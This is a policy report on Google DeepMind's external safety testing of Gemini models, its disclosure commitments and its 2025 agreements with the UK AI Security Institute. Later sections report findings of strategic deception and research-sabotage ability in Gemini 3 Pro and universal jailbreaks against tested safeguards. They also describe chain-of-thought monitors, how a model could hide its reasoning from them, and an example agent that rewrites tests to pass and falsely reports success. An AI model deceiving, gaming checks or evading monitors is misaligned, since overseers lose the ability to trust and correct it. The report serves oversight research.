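Google had now signed a text covering all its frontier models, which the 2023 announcements had not secured. But the text does not require companies to give any government a model, and the words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no government took part.

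The UK also has no special claim under it. A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. The AI Security Institute could be involved only as an independent tester, or as a body that the American government considered appropriate.

### The release and the two model cards

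On 25 March, Google released "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental", which it said beat its rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins". It published no safety report. Within days it had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME.

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that the spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. They also noted that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major new model.

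The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google released such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a model card at the production launch. However, this release was open to every free user, which does not seem limited.

Google published the first model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card describes red teaming by specialists and automated systems, and checks by evaluators who were not on the team that built the model, but it does not mention any outside organisation. Its only safety figures compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on automated checks of, for example, policy violations and the tone of refusals. The card lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results for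 them.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that either Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it had finished them and was holding back the results until a full release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google rejected as "inaccurate" any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments.

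On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included test results. The model had not reached any of the framework's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. But it had crossed a lower alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. On one set of hacking challenges it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones, according to the 9 May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

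The longer card was also the first to mention outside testers. In the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google wrote that it used "third party external testers" but was reporting only its own results. It did not name the testers or say whether any government was among them. Google's own experts did not ask the model open-ended questions about chemical risks, but the outside testers did cover chemistry. The public therefore has Google's multiple-choice scores for chemistry but not the findings of the outside testers, who examined it in more depth.

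Google disclosed more about an older model, Gemini 1.5. In a report on 22 April to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Google (2025) wrote that "a government body" was among the outside groups that had tested the model. It did not name the body or say whether the test came before release. The disclosure makes it more likely that the institute tested Gemini 1.5 at some point, but the body could equally have been American.

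A full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in the summer with a section on external safety testing, but it still did not name the testers. The campaign group PauseAI wrote in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that no document Google published up to June stated whether governments had taken part in the testing. The group called a protest for 30 June.

### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

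PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) on 29 August. Its 60 signatories were parliamentarians from across the political parties, including the former Defence Secretary Lord Browne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron. The published list has since grown to 63, of whom 14 are members of the House of Commons and the rest sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had recruited signatories by writing to their MPs.

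The letter accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" and cited Paragraph VIII in particular. It complained that no safety report came with the release, that the later card lacked substantial detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the institute was involved. It asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
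- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models
- state for each release which governments and other outsiders tested the model, and exactly when.

Other companies were open to the same charge. xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research 22 days after launching the tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because the company was close by.

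A Google DeepMind spokesperson answered that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said the company's models went through rigorous safety checks "as part of our development process", including checks by the institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This was the first time Google had confirmed that the institute had the model.

The spokesperson also told TIME that other outside experts had received the model, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But by Google's account, which TIME paraphrased, the institute received it only after the release on 25 March. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the same general statement but omits the timing. Its readers could easily have concluded that the institute had tested the model before launch, as it probably had with Gemini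 Ultra in 2024.

### Whether Google broke the commitments

The charge under Paragraph VIII is stronger. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that Google "explicitly" broke this paragraph by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Google did leave the question open for five months. It could not easily have relied on the exception for commercial secrets, which is in Paragraph VII and applies to the first six paragraphs. Google also disclosed the institute's involvement in August without apparent harm.

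Google could defend itself in two ways. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so an explanation in August might still count. The paragraph also refers to the company's process for assessing risks, and Google could say that its report to the OECD had explained this process in general terms and that it did not have to account for each model separately. Both defences fit the wording but defeat most of its purpose. People need to know who has tested a model while they are deciding whether to rely on it, and a company that can choose when to answer, and about which model, has promised almost nothing. "Explicitly" is too strong a word for the breach, but Google did not do what most readers would have understood the paragraph to require.

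The case under Paragraph I is less clear. PauseAI claims only that Google broke the paragraph's "spirit" by publishing the model's first safety report weeks after the release and without mentioning any outside tests. But Paragraph I covers assessing risks before deployment, not publishing the results, and Google says it ran internal tests before the release.

It is not certain which tests those were. According to the longer card, Google's tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made the company confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The framework allows this inference because Google sets its alert thresholds low enough to leave a margin until the next regular round of tests. Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on Gemini 2.0's results and completed the tests for severe risks afterwards.

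The model cards do not make clear whether the framework tests came before release. The 16 April card listed them among the evaluations done "prior to release". By 9 May, Google had removed that phrase and moved the framework tests to a separate section. This may only be a change of wording. If the tests did come after release, the public was already using the model when Google learned that it had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

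After TIME published Google's admission that the institute had received the model only after its release, some supporters of the letter argued that the letter had understated the breach. The signatories had complained about Google's silence on the institute's role, but the institute had played no role before the release. These supporters argued that Google had therefore also violated Paragraph I, which calls for assessment before deployment and mentions outside evaluations. They thought it reasonable to guess that no other outsider had received the model early.

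The Seoul commitments do not support calling this a literal breach. Companies need only consider outside results "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them, and the UK is not Google's home government. The admission matters more as a departure from the early testing that Sunak had announced at Bletchley Park. The Seoul commitments do little to protect early access, because a company can meet them without giving the institute any model before release.

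### Whether Google's accounts fit together

Google later described its outside testing more fully to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Google did not answer FLI's July 2025 survey, according to *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Its answers to the next survey cite TIME's article about the letter, so Google wrote them after 29 August, and probably before Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model in November.

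In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Google said that independent organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release, and it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy, cyberattacks, and extremism. At least one tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. Testers gave interim findings before launch and continued testing afterwards.

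The Future of Life Institute's assessment adds that the testers had black-box access to a version called "Preview 05-06" for three to five weeks. This detail does not appear in Google's printed answers to the survey. The non-profit also drew on the technical report, which is probably where the version name comes from.

The name is a problem for Google's account. Preview 05-06 was an updated version that Google released in May 2025, ahead of the developer conference that began on 20 May, as Heise's *I/O edition* reported. By then the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for about six weeks. Whether anyone tested the model "before deployment" depends on which release Google meant:

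- The first release, on 25 March. The testers would then have had an earlier version, and the name in the assessment would be wrong or incomplete.
- The release of the updated preview in early May. The testers would have needed a copy by mid-April, which is possible, though Google has not mentioned it.
- The general release of the finished model in mid-June. This came about six weeks after the preview, which leaves enough time for three to five weeks of testing.

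The June release is the most likely, because it fits the version name and Doshi's explanation in April that an experimental release comes before the real launch. Google mentioned only internal tests when Fortune asked about testing on 2 April, and again in the first model card. If outsiders had spent more than three weeks with the model before 25 March, Google would have had good reason to mention it on either occasion.

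On this reading, Google's statements are consistent. Outside testers worked on the model before the June launch, the institute received it after 25 March, and Google could describe all of this as testing during development. But its definition of "deployment" would have to exclude a product open to hundreds of millions of people. In its own procedures, Google treated the March version as more than a trial. According to the first card, Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the test data and "made release decisions" for that version.

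The institute's absence from Google's survey answers is also hard to explain. The question gave the UK institute as an example of a tester to list, and OpenAI named it in its answer about GPT-5. If Google counted everything before June as pre-deployment, and the institute had received the model in April or May, Google could have listed it too. The institute may have received the model even later, after the June launch. Or Google may have listed only testers it had commissioned, which may not include a government body. Google also introduced its list with "including", so it may have left the institute out of a partial list.

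For the same reason, the conditions Google described may not apply to the institute. The named testers used an API with the safety filters for their subject turned off, but apparently did not receive a helpful-only version, which OpenAI provided for GPT-5. They had higher usage limits than ordinary customers. Google did not log their questions or the model's answers, which matches the term the institute had reportedly negotiated for itself in 2023. Google published its own summaries of the testers' findings and had the final say over their content.

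### What is not known about the institute's test

Google has not given the date the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could be any time from 25 March to 29 August. The institute's findings could have shaped the finished version only if the institute received the model before the June launch.

The version is also unknown, which matters more for safeguard results than for hacking results. The March and May versions were about equally good at hacking tasks, and Google found that each solved between 21 and 22 of a broad set of 48 challenges. But the May version was clearly better at following instructions while remaining safe, so a test of the March version's safeguards might not apply to the May version.

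Neither Google nor the institute has published what the test found, what kind of access the institute had, or whether Google changed anything as a result. The findings on cyberattacks would be the most useful, because Google's own tests had put the model above the alert threshold but below the critical level. The distance between the two is a matter of judgement, so a second opinion from specialists would be valuable, but any the institute gave came after the model was public.

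Meeting the letter's third demand, for the names and exact dates of outside tests, would have settled most of these points. Google wrote in its survey answers that it planned to publish more about its outside testing.

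## November 2025 to December 2026: access to Gemini 3 Pro and later models

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it announced that it had given the AI Security Institute early access. Neither has published the institute's findings. The institute is not known to have had access to most of the Gemini models that followed in 2026, and no results are known for those models. In October 2026 the government said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of AI models, but did not name them.

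### What Google said about Gemini 3

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In the safety passage of the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI".

This was clearer than Google's statements about earlier models. The post appeared on launch day and used the past tense, so the institute must have received some version of the model before the public did. Google had taken five months to disclose the institute's involvement with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute had received only after release.

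The timing mattered because Google released Gemini 3 Pro on launch day to all users of the Gemini app, which had over 650 million monthly users. It also put a new Gemini model into its search engine on launch day for the first time.

Google did not say when the institute received the model, how long it had access, or whether the safety filters were on. Google wrote that it had "obtained independent assessments" from three other testers, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but said only that it had given the institute access. It may have been reluctant to speak for a government body, but its wording does not make clear whether the institute had finished testing, or reported anything to Google, by launch day.

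Google held back Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning problems, and planned to release it to paying subscribers some weeks later, after further safety evaluations and comments from "safety testers". Google did not say whether the institute was one of these testers.

Three weeks after the launch, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". Gemini 3 Pro was the company's leading model at the time, so the institute very probably tested it. But the only testers Isaac and Larter name for Gemini 3 are again Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

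### The Gemini 3 Pro safety report

Google published the results of some outside tests in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which came out the same month. The testers chose their own methods and reported on six subjects:

- Chemical and biological weapons: the model could save time for trained people, but gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes hindered them.
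- Radiological and nuclear weapons: the potential for misuse was "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
- Cyberattacks: the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, but still had difficulty with hard ones.
- Extremism and harm to democracy: overtly harmful replies were rare across about 75,000 prompts.
- Sabotage of AI research: the model was better at this than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently manage complex sabotage.
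- Deception: the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Google wrote that the findings on weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage were consistent with its own, but did not say the same of the findings on deception. Its experts accepted that deceptive behaviour might affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting stealthily and at understanding its own circumstances.

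None of these findings can be credited to the institute, because Google attributes them all to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)". The subjects of the findings do not identify the testers either, because several organisations could have produced the same kind of finding about Gemini 3 Pro. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of companies' practices, records that the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The UK institute and Apollo Research both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misaligned behaviour.

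Google's summaries may contain nothing from the institute. Google described the testers as "specialist independent groups" chosen for their expertise, which sounds more like commissioned firms than a government body. The same comparison gives 22 September 2025 as the date the institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least one of Google's competitors has let such a date become public.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the site thezvi, criticised Google for not naming the testers. He hoped that they included government institutes but saw nothing to verify it, and suggested that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on release day. This seems a modest request, since only Google and the testers have seen both sets of results and readers have to take Google's word that the two agree.

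The outside testers worked on what Google called "a similar earlier version" of the model. Google's own measurements showed no material change in capability between that version and the final one, so it is reasonable to apply results about scientific knowledge or hacking skill to the final version. Results about refusals are less reliable for the final version, because a company can change how a model responds to harmful requests without changing its capability. Google did not say whether the institute had the same version as the outside testers.

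An independent opinion would have been most useful on cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's existing test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, so the test could measure little further improvement. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level partly because it completed none of 13 new, more realistic challenges from start to finish. Google called those results preliminary.

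### What the Trends Report shows about Gemini

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools results from more than 30 AI systems. The institute wrote that it wanted to show general trends, not compare developers, and that it does "not label specific models or companies".

Gemini 3 Pro is outside the report's main scope, which is models released between 2022 and October 2025. Earlier Gemini models are probably included, since Google had confirmed that the institute tested Gemini 2.5, but readers cannot identify them. Many of the charts show only the best score any model had reached by a given date, so a Gemini model that came second would not affect the line. The charts also place models by release date, but matching a result to a Gemini launch would be a guess because developers often release models within weeks of one another.

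In the pooled results, the best models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suited to someone starting a career in the field in late 2023, and about half two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete a cyber task that would normally need ten years of experience, but it did not say which company had made the model.

The institute had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. If those systems included a Gemini model, the institute had got past that model's safeguards.

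This does not show whether Gemini's safeguards were strong or weak. The institute needed ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards with a publicly known method. Getting past those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. Gemini's safeguards could have been close to either in strength. The institute named techniques from OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from Google, as examples of better protection. That is weak evidence about Gemini, since these were only examples.

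The institute was more open about its access to models in general. Developers gave it API access to checkpoints, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. It often could not fine-tune the models, and it gave this as one reason it might have underestimated what they could do. If Google's arrangements were typical, the institute could query Gemini but not fine-tune it.

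### The parliamentary question of January 2026

In a written question submitted on 2 January 2026, a parliamentarian took it as fact that the institute had received early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether it had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or had access to. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan cited commercial and security sensitivities and said the institute aimed to publish results where possible. Narayan did not confirm or correct the statement about access to Gemini 3.

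Secrecy is reasonable before a launch, when naming a model could reveal a company's plans. The case for it is weaker for models that are already public, which the question was about. The government has not always kept to this policy. In June 2026 a minister confirmed in the House of Lords that the institute had tested two Anthropic models before their launch. The public knows about the early access to Gemini 3 only because Google chose to mention it.

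### The Gemini releases of 2026

Google DeepMind's list of published cards, *Model cards*, has 16 Gemini entries dated 2026. The table covers these and the other releases since Gemini 3 Pro. Some dates may be later than the model's release date, because Google changes the date when it updates a card.

| Model | Date of card or launch | Institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Early access, according to Google |
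| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | None known |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | None known |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | None known |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | None known |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | None known |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | None known |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | None known |
| Image, audio and Omni models | February to November 2026 | None known |
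| Gemini 4 Argon | Launched 30 September 2026, card 13 October | Possibly covered by the government's October statement |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | None known |

No published result from the institute is known for any model in the table.

The institute may never have asked for access to most of these models. Flash and Flash-Lite are Google's faster and cheaper lines, and the institute concentrates on the models most likely to be dangerous. Under the process Google described for Gemini 3 Pro, Google itself assesses the first release of a new frontier model for severe risks, and reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better.

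Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most important gap in the institute's announced testing before the autumn. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks at the time. Google may have considered more outside testing unnecessary because the institute had already seen an earlier version. Or the institute may have tested the model without any announcement, as it probably did with Gemini Ultra in 2024.

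The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", but does not specify which models the institute should receive. No UK law requires Google to involve the institute, so Google can decide case by case when doing so is appropriate.

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way of testing a model in which neither side sees the other's confidential information. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that in earlier outside testing, either the testers had to reveal their questions to the company or the company had to hand over its weights. The institute and the companies had faced this problem in 2023.

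The pilot used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects the data inside it even from the computer's owner. Cryptographic checks let both sides confirm that the protection is in place.

*Example: a confidential set of biology questions*

A tester has written 300 questions about handling viruses and wants to keep them secret. The developer wants to keep its model's weights secret.

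With ordinary API access, the tester sends questions to the developer's computers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the tester has no easy way to check.

In a double-blind test, the tester and the developer first approve the software that will run in the enclave. The tester then puts in the questions, and the developer puts in the model. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the tester receives the results. The developer doesn't see the questions or the answers, and the tester doesn't see the model's weights.

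If the developer releases a new version, the tester can reuse the same questions. The developer has had no chance to train the model on them, so a better score is more likely to reflect a real improvement.

The pilot used a small model that was already public. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts.

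The UK institute was not among the partners that Google named. OpenMined mentions it only in connection with a trial in 2024, two years before Google's pilot, in which the institute and Anthropic, one of Google's competitors, used the same software. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had anything secret to protect. The trial showed which features the software still lacked.

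If Google offered the method for its leading models, the institute would no longer have to rely on a promise that nobody was recording its tests. Isaac and colleagues suggested that it would suit sensitive evaluations by government bodies. But it might not be enough for classified questions, because the pilot's enclave was in Google's own cloud and the institute had agreed in 2023 not to send classified material to computers outside government.

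The method also does not give testers deeper access, since the weights stay hidden from them. The developer still depends on the testers to explain any fault they find.

### Gemini 4 and the October statement

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that the model went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News), Google was keeping it from the public for now so that hackers could not misuse it. Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access and planned to collect testers' comments before a wide release, according to the same article, which did not mention the UK.

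On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of advanced AI models". It said this followed work with leading developers and the US government, but it did not name a company or model.

The statement does not show that the institute had received anything from Google. Argon was an obvious candidate because it was the first model of a new Gemini generation, Google had unveiled it 12 days earlier, and outside testers already had it. But other developers also had new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The reference to the US government could mean that American officials helped the institute get access, or only that the two governments shared methods.

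The day after the statement, Google published Argon's model card and a post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). It also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is at least 90 pages long. The report has one section on independent external testing and another on "Working with Other Third Parties". The second section may cover bodies that Google did not commission as testers, such as governments, but the headings include no names.

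The staged launch makes it harder to say what counts as testing before release. In early October, cybersecurity experts outside Google were using Argon, but the public was not. The parliamentarians who wrote to Hassabis in 2025 wanted a model to count as deployed once the public could use it. By that standard, a test by the institute during the restricted period would have come before deployment. But the first users could already have exploited a dangerous flaw, so safety depended partly on how well Google had vetted them.

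Google began the launch of its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in a similar way. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its announcement on 28 October. The next day, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that only cyber defenders could use it. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has none for Carbon, though it includes one dated 5 November for another Gemini model.

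## December 2025: what the research partnership covers

In December 2025 the UK government and Google DeepMind announced two agreements together. The first is a public memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of shared intent, between DSIT and Google. It gives the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models but includes no promise of access before release. The second is a research MoU between the institute and Google DeepMind, which neither side appears to have published. Google DeepMind has since credited one study, in a single sentence, to joint work with the institute.

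### The published agreement and the unpublished one

Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December. The legal parties are the Secretary of State, acting on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC.

The institute announced the other agreement the same day. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* calls it "the research MOU" and describes it as part of DSIT's broader partnership with the company. Isaac and Larter also wrote of a new memorandum "focused on foundational security and safety research". This is almost certainly a separate document from the DSIT text, which covers schools, public services and fusion energy as well as security, and does not list the research topics that the two posts announced.

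Westminster Brief reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentarian in March 2026 that the "full details" of the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on its website. But the government's page for Google DeepMind contains only the agreement that Kendall and Hassabis signed.

The known details of the research MoU come from the two posts and an interview. Google DeepMind said that it would share models, data and ideas with the institute, publish joint reports, combine the two teams' expertise and hold technical discussions. In the interview, published in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025), its director of responsibility, William Isaac, said that no money would change hands, that both sides would contribute people and research resources, and that the researchers would publish their results.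 The work would concern questions "on the horizon" rather than current models.

Most of what a research contract would normally settle is not public. This includes how long the research agreement lasts, how many people work on it, whether the institute's researchers can study the models' inner workings, and whether Google can delay or edit a joint paper.

### The security section, clause by clause

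The published text has one short section on AI security. Its first specific commitment is "enhanced technical information exchange" between Google DeepMind and the institute, on subjects including economic effects, emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating.

This could be valuable, because a developer learns some things long before an outside tester can. For example, Google DeepMind knows how much of its research is done by AI systems, which the institute could not discover by testing a finished model. However, the clause does not specify what Google DeepMind must report, or how often. It also refers to "enhanced" exchange without describing the earlier arrangement, so outsiders have no baseline for judging whether it has improved.

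The next commitment is to joint research on "AI safety, security and societal resilience". Societal resilience means society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The text lists no projects, staff numbers or deadlines.

Under the partnership, Google DeepMind will provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models". This appears to be the first published text signed by both sides that gives the institute access to Google's models, which makes it firmer than the 2023 announcements. But its wording on timing is weaker, because it drops "early" from the "early or priority access" that Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023.

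"Technical" suggests more access than an ordinary customer's account provides, but "priority" does not specify when that access begins. Google could meet both terms by giving the institute generous access to a model on the day of its launch, or a week later. Because the clause is attached to joint research, Google could also argue that the access is for research projects and not for safety tests. The security section does not mention testing or evaluation.

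Like the 2023 announcement, the section leaves open which models the institute will receive, in what form, and what Google will do if the institute finds something dangerous. It also does not specify how long the institute will have with each model.

The partnership omits early access, but Google had announced early access to Gemini 3 Pro only a month before and may have regarded testing as a matter for its older, unpublished arrangements with the institute. Google accepted clearer terms in the United States in May 2026, when it was one of three companies to reach agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*, these agreements allow the US government to review models before they reach the market.

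Google DeepMind will also work with the UK government to "explore" using AI for the country's cyber defence, including finding and fixing threats on a large scale. This commitment is to the government as a whole, not to the institute. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions two possible tools: Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws in software, and CodeMender, which repairs them.

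### General terms and the rest of the deal

The MoU lasts 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so it would give ministers no legal remedy if Google withheld a model from the institute. It creates no financial commitments, and neither side has to pursue a commercial deal. The two sides cannot exchange personal data without a separate agreement. The MoU also includes a provision on conflicts of interest in government purchasing.

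The government has since reorganised the department that signed the MoU. On 4 September 2026 a parliamentary committee addressed its letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to Narayan as a minister in the Cabinet Office and the "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". The MoU probably survives, because Kendall signed on behalf of the Crown and not only her own department. It is less clear which department now has to make sure Google keeps to it.

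Most of the MoU concerns public services and science. Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments, will explore a "Gemini for Government" service, and will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. British scientists will get priority access to its research tools, such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and the WeatherNext forecasting models. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* is mostly about these plans and an automated laboratory that the company would open in Britain in 2026 to search for new materials, including superconductors.

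### Three research areas or two

Google DeepMind announced three areas of joint research with the institute: monitoring how AI systems reason, understanding their social and emotional effects, and assessing their effects on the economy. The institute's post listed only the first and third.

The institute called its two areas "initial", so it may have planned to add the third later. Its own researchers released a large trial on emotional attachment to AI the same month, so it was interested in the subject. The two teams may not yet have agreed on a project, or the institute may just have written a shorter post. Without the text of the research MoU, there is no way to check whether it covers social and emotional effects.

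The posts also differ on what Google will share. Google DeepMind offered access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas", while the institute mentioned only data and ideas and described the sharing as two-way. The difference matters most for the work on reasoning, which depends on access to the right models.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

A monitor is a second automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat. The company can then block the answer, substitute a safer action or ask a person to review the case.

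Both announcements refer to earlier joint work on this subject. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Six of the paper's 41 authors were from the institute and 11 from Google DeepMind, with others from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research groups. They wrote as individuals, arguing for a research programme rather than reporting new experiments.

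Its main argument is based on how transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, pass information through their layers in only one direction as they produce each piece of text. To build on the result of a long series of steps, the model has to write something down and read it back. On a sufficiently hard task, some of the reasoning therefore has to appear in the text. Serious sabotage or an escape from the company's control would probably require planning this complex, so a monitor would be able to read some of it.

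Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Researchers have caught misbehavior by finding phrases such as "Let's hack" in a model's chain of thought. This habit is useful but less dependable, since training could remove it.

*Example: an agent that cheats on a programming task*

Researchers ask an AI agent to make a program run faster and tell it that automatic tests will check the work. In half the trials, they also give the agent a reason to cheat, for instance by making the task impossible.

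In one trial, the agent writes in its chain of thought that it can't meet the target and will change the tests so that they always pass. It then does so and reports success.

The researchers give one monitor only the agent's actions and another both the actions and the chain of thought. They count how many cases of cheating each monitor catches and how often it wrongly flags honest work.

They then repeat the trials after telling the agent that a monitor is reading its reasoning. If the second monitor now catches far fewer cases, the agent can hide its plans when it has a reason to.

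Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. Companies increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, however the model reaches them, and with enough such training the reasoning could drift away from readable English. A model trained to produce reasoning that looks good may learn to write acceptable text while reaching its answer another way. Rewarding only the final answer can have the same effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Some new designs also let a model reason at length in numbers without writing anything.

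They recommended that developers measure how well outsiders can monitor each model, publish the results, and take them into account in decisions about training and release. If a model became harder to monitor during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring has limits. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and a chain of thought can look harmless while the real reasoning stays inside the network. Detecting nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. They also thought that a strict rule against training the chain of thought could be a mistake, because some such training might make models behave better.

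*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes asking an ordinary language model to grade each chain of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The grading takes little enough compute to repeat often. But a high score on both does not prove that the text reflects how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

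The institute can test whether a finished model's reasoning is readable, but only the developer has the checkpoints and training records needed to find out when and why it became less readable. A partnership could add a great deal by giving the institute access to them. It is not publicly known whether Google DeepMind has shared either.

### Social and emotional effects

Google DeepMind's second research area is "socioaffective misalignment". Isaac and Larter used the term for cases where a model follows instructions correctly but behaves in ways that do not fit with human wellbeing.

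Suppose a lonely man asks a chatbot to talk to him every evening and always be kind. After several months he has stopped seeing his friends, because the chatbot is easier company. The chatbot has followed every instruction, and at each point he would have said he was satisfied.

The idea comes from Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, a paper co-written by researchers from Google DeepMind and the institute. They objected to the common assumption in AI safety that people have fixed preferences which a system should learn and satisfy. A system that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants, so it could appear to please the user partly because it has shaped their preferences. They expected the problem to grow as AI systems remember more about each user and carry out more tasks for them, since both make a system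 harder to replace.

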